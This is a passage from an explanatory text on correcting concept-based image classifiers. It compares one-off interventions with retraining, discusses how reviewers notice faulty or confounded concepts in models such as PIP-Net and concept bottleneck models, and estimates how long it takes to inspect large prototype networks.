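| | Intervention | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| What the person corrects | One score for one image | A concept or its use |
| Effect on later images | None | The same correction applies |
| Needs training data | No | Yes |
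| Can fix a bad concept | For that image only | Yes |
| Can fix bad use of a good concept | No | Yes |
| Main risk | The answer gets worse if the score leaks | Other answers change too |

Enouen and Galhotra argue that interventions leave systematic faults in place, so the model repeats the same mistake on the next image. Suppose a new X-ray machine makes the model miss bone spurs in 10% of knees. A radiologist who relies on interventions has to check every X-ray, because she does not know which ones the model has misread. Correcting the extractor once could save most of that work.

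An intervention also cannot correct a wrong rule in the label predictor. When the pneumonia model underestimates the risk for a patient with asthma, its "asthma" input is already right, and the weight on that input needs correcting. A doctor could get a higher estimate by setting the input to "absent", but she would be entering a false value.

Retraining can make a model less accurate. The "ignore grey" rule seems to have made the model worse at recognising the other two classes, and the COVID model lost accuracy when its retraining included nothing to preserve its good concepts. An intervention cannot affect any other patient, so it is safer when a decision is urgent and the person is sure of the correct value. Developers can also combine interventions with retraining by saving the radiologist's corrections and using them as concept labels the next time they train the extractor. This gives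 them new labels for some of the images on which it fails.

### What the person has to recognise

All these methods depend on someone noticing the fault. Laypeople could do this for the bird images because they only had to check whether the highlighted patch showed the bird or the background. But this check would not catch a model that recognises "leg colour" from the head, since the head is also part of the bird. It would also miss the traces of image compression that misled the networks tested by Hoffmann and colleagues.

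Whether people see a concept as an image patch or a name also affects how they judge it. In Enouen and Galhotra's study, pairs of students who reviewed the same PIP-Net model, which shows concepts as image patches, agreed on 97.9% of the bird task and 82.4% of the cat and dog task. For the named concepts of the post-hoc CBM, agreement was only 51.4% and 44.8%. The students had to decide whether a patch focused on the right object, while for a name they had to decide whether the concept seemed irrelevant or did not cause the answer, which leaves more room for opinion.

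When concepts come from human labels, a reviewer who reads only their names can also miss faults. "Leg colour" is a sensible basis for identifying a bird, so the reviewer will keep it even if its score depends on the bird's head. To find that fault, the reviewer has to test the score on images.

Large models also take a long time to inspect. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), which proposes a way to edit part-prototype networks in real time, describes a user study with a network of 1,509 prototypes. The researchers had added confounding patches to the training images and chosen a version of the network that relied on them. They judged 27 of the prototypes, fewer than one in 50, to be clearly confounded. At five images per prototype and six seconds per image, as in the ProtoPDebug study, one person would need more than 12 hours to check them all. Checking the concepts with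 the largest weights first, as Bontempelli and colleagues suggest, would reveal the most harmful ones sooner.

Even a careful inspection finds only the concepts the model is using at the time, so someone has to inspect the model again after each correction. "Water" became important only after people had removed "lake", and the sea only after they had rejected other backgrounds. When the reviewers accepted the last bird prototypes, 3 of the 78 patches they saw still showed only background. The process stopped because none of the three was a prototype's strongest match. A separate test on birds with unfamiliar backgrounds would show how much these patches matter.
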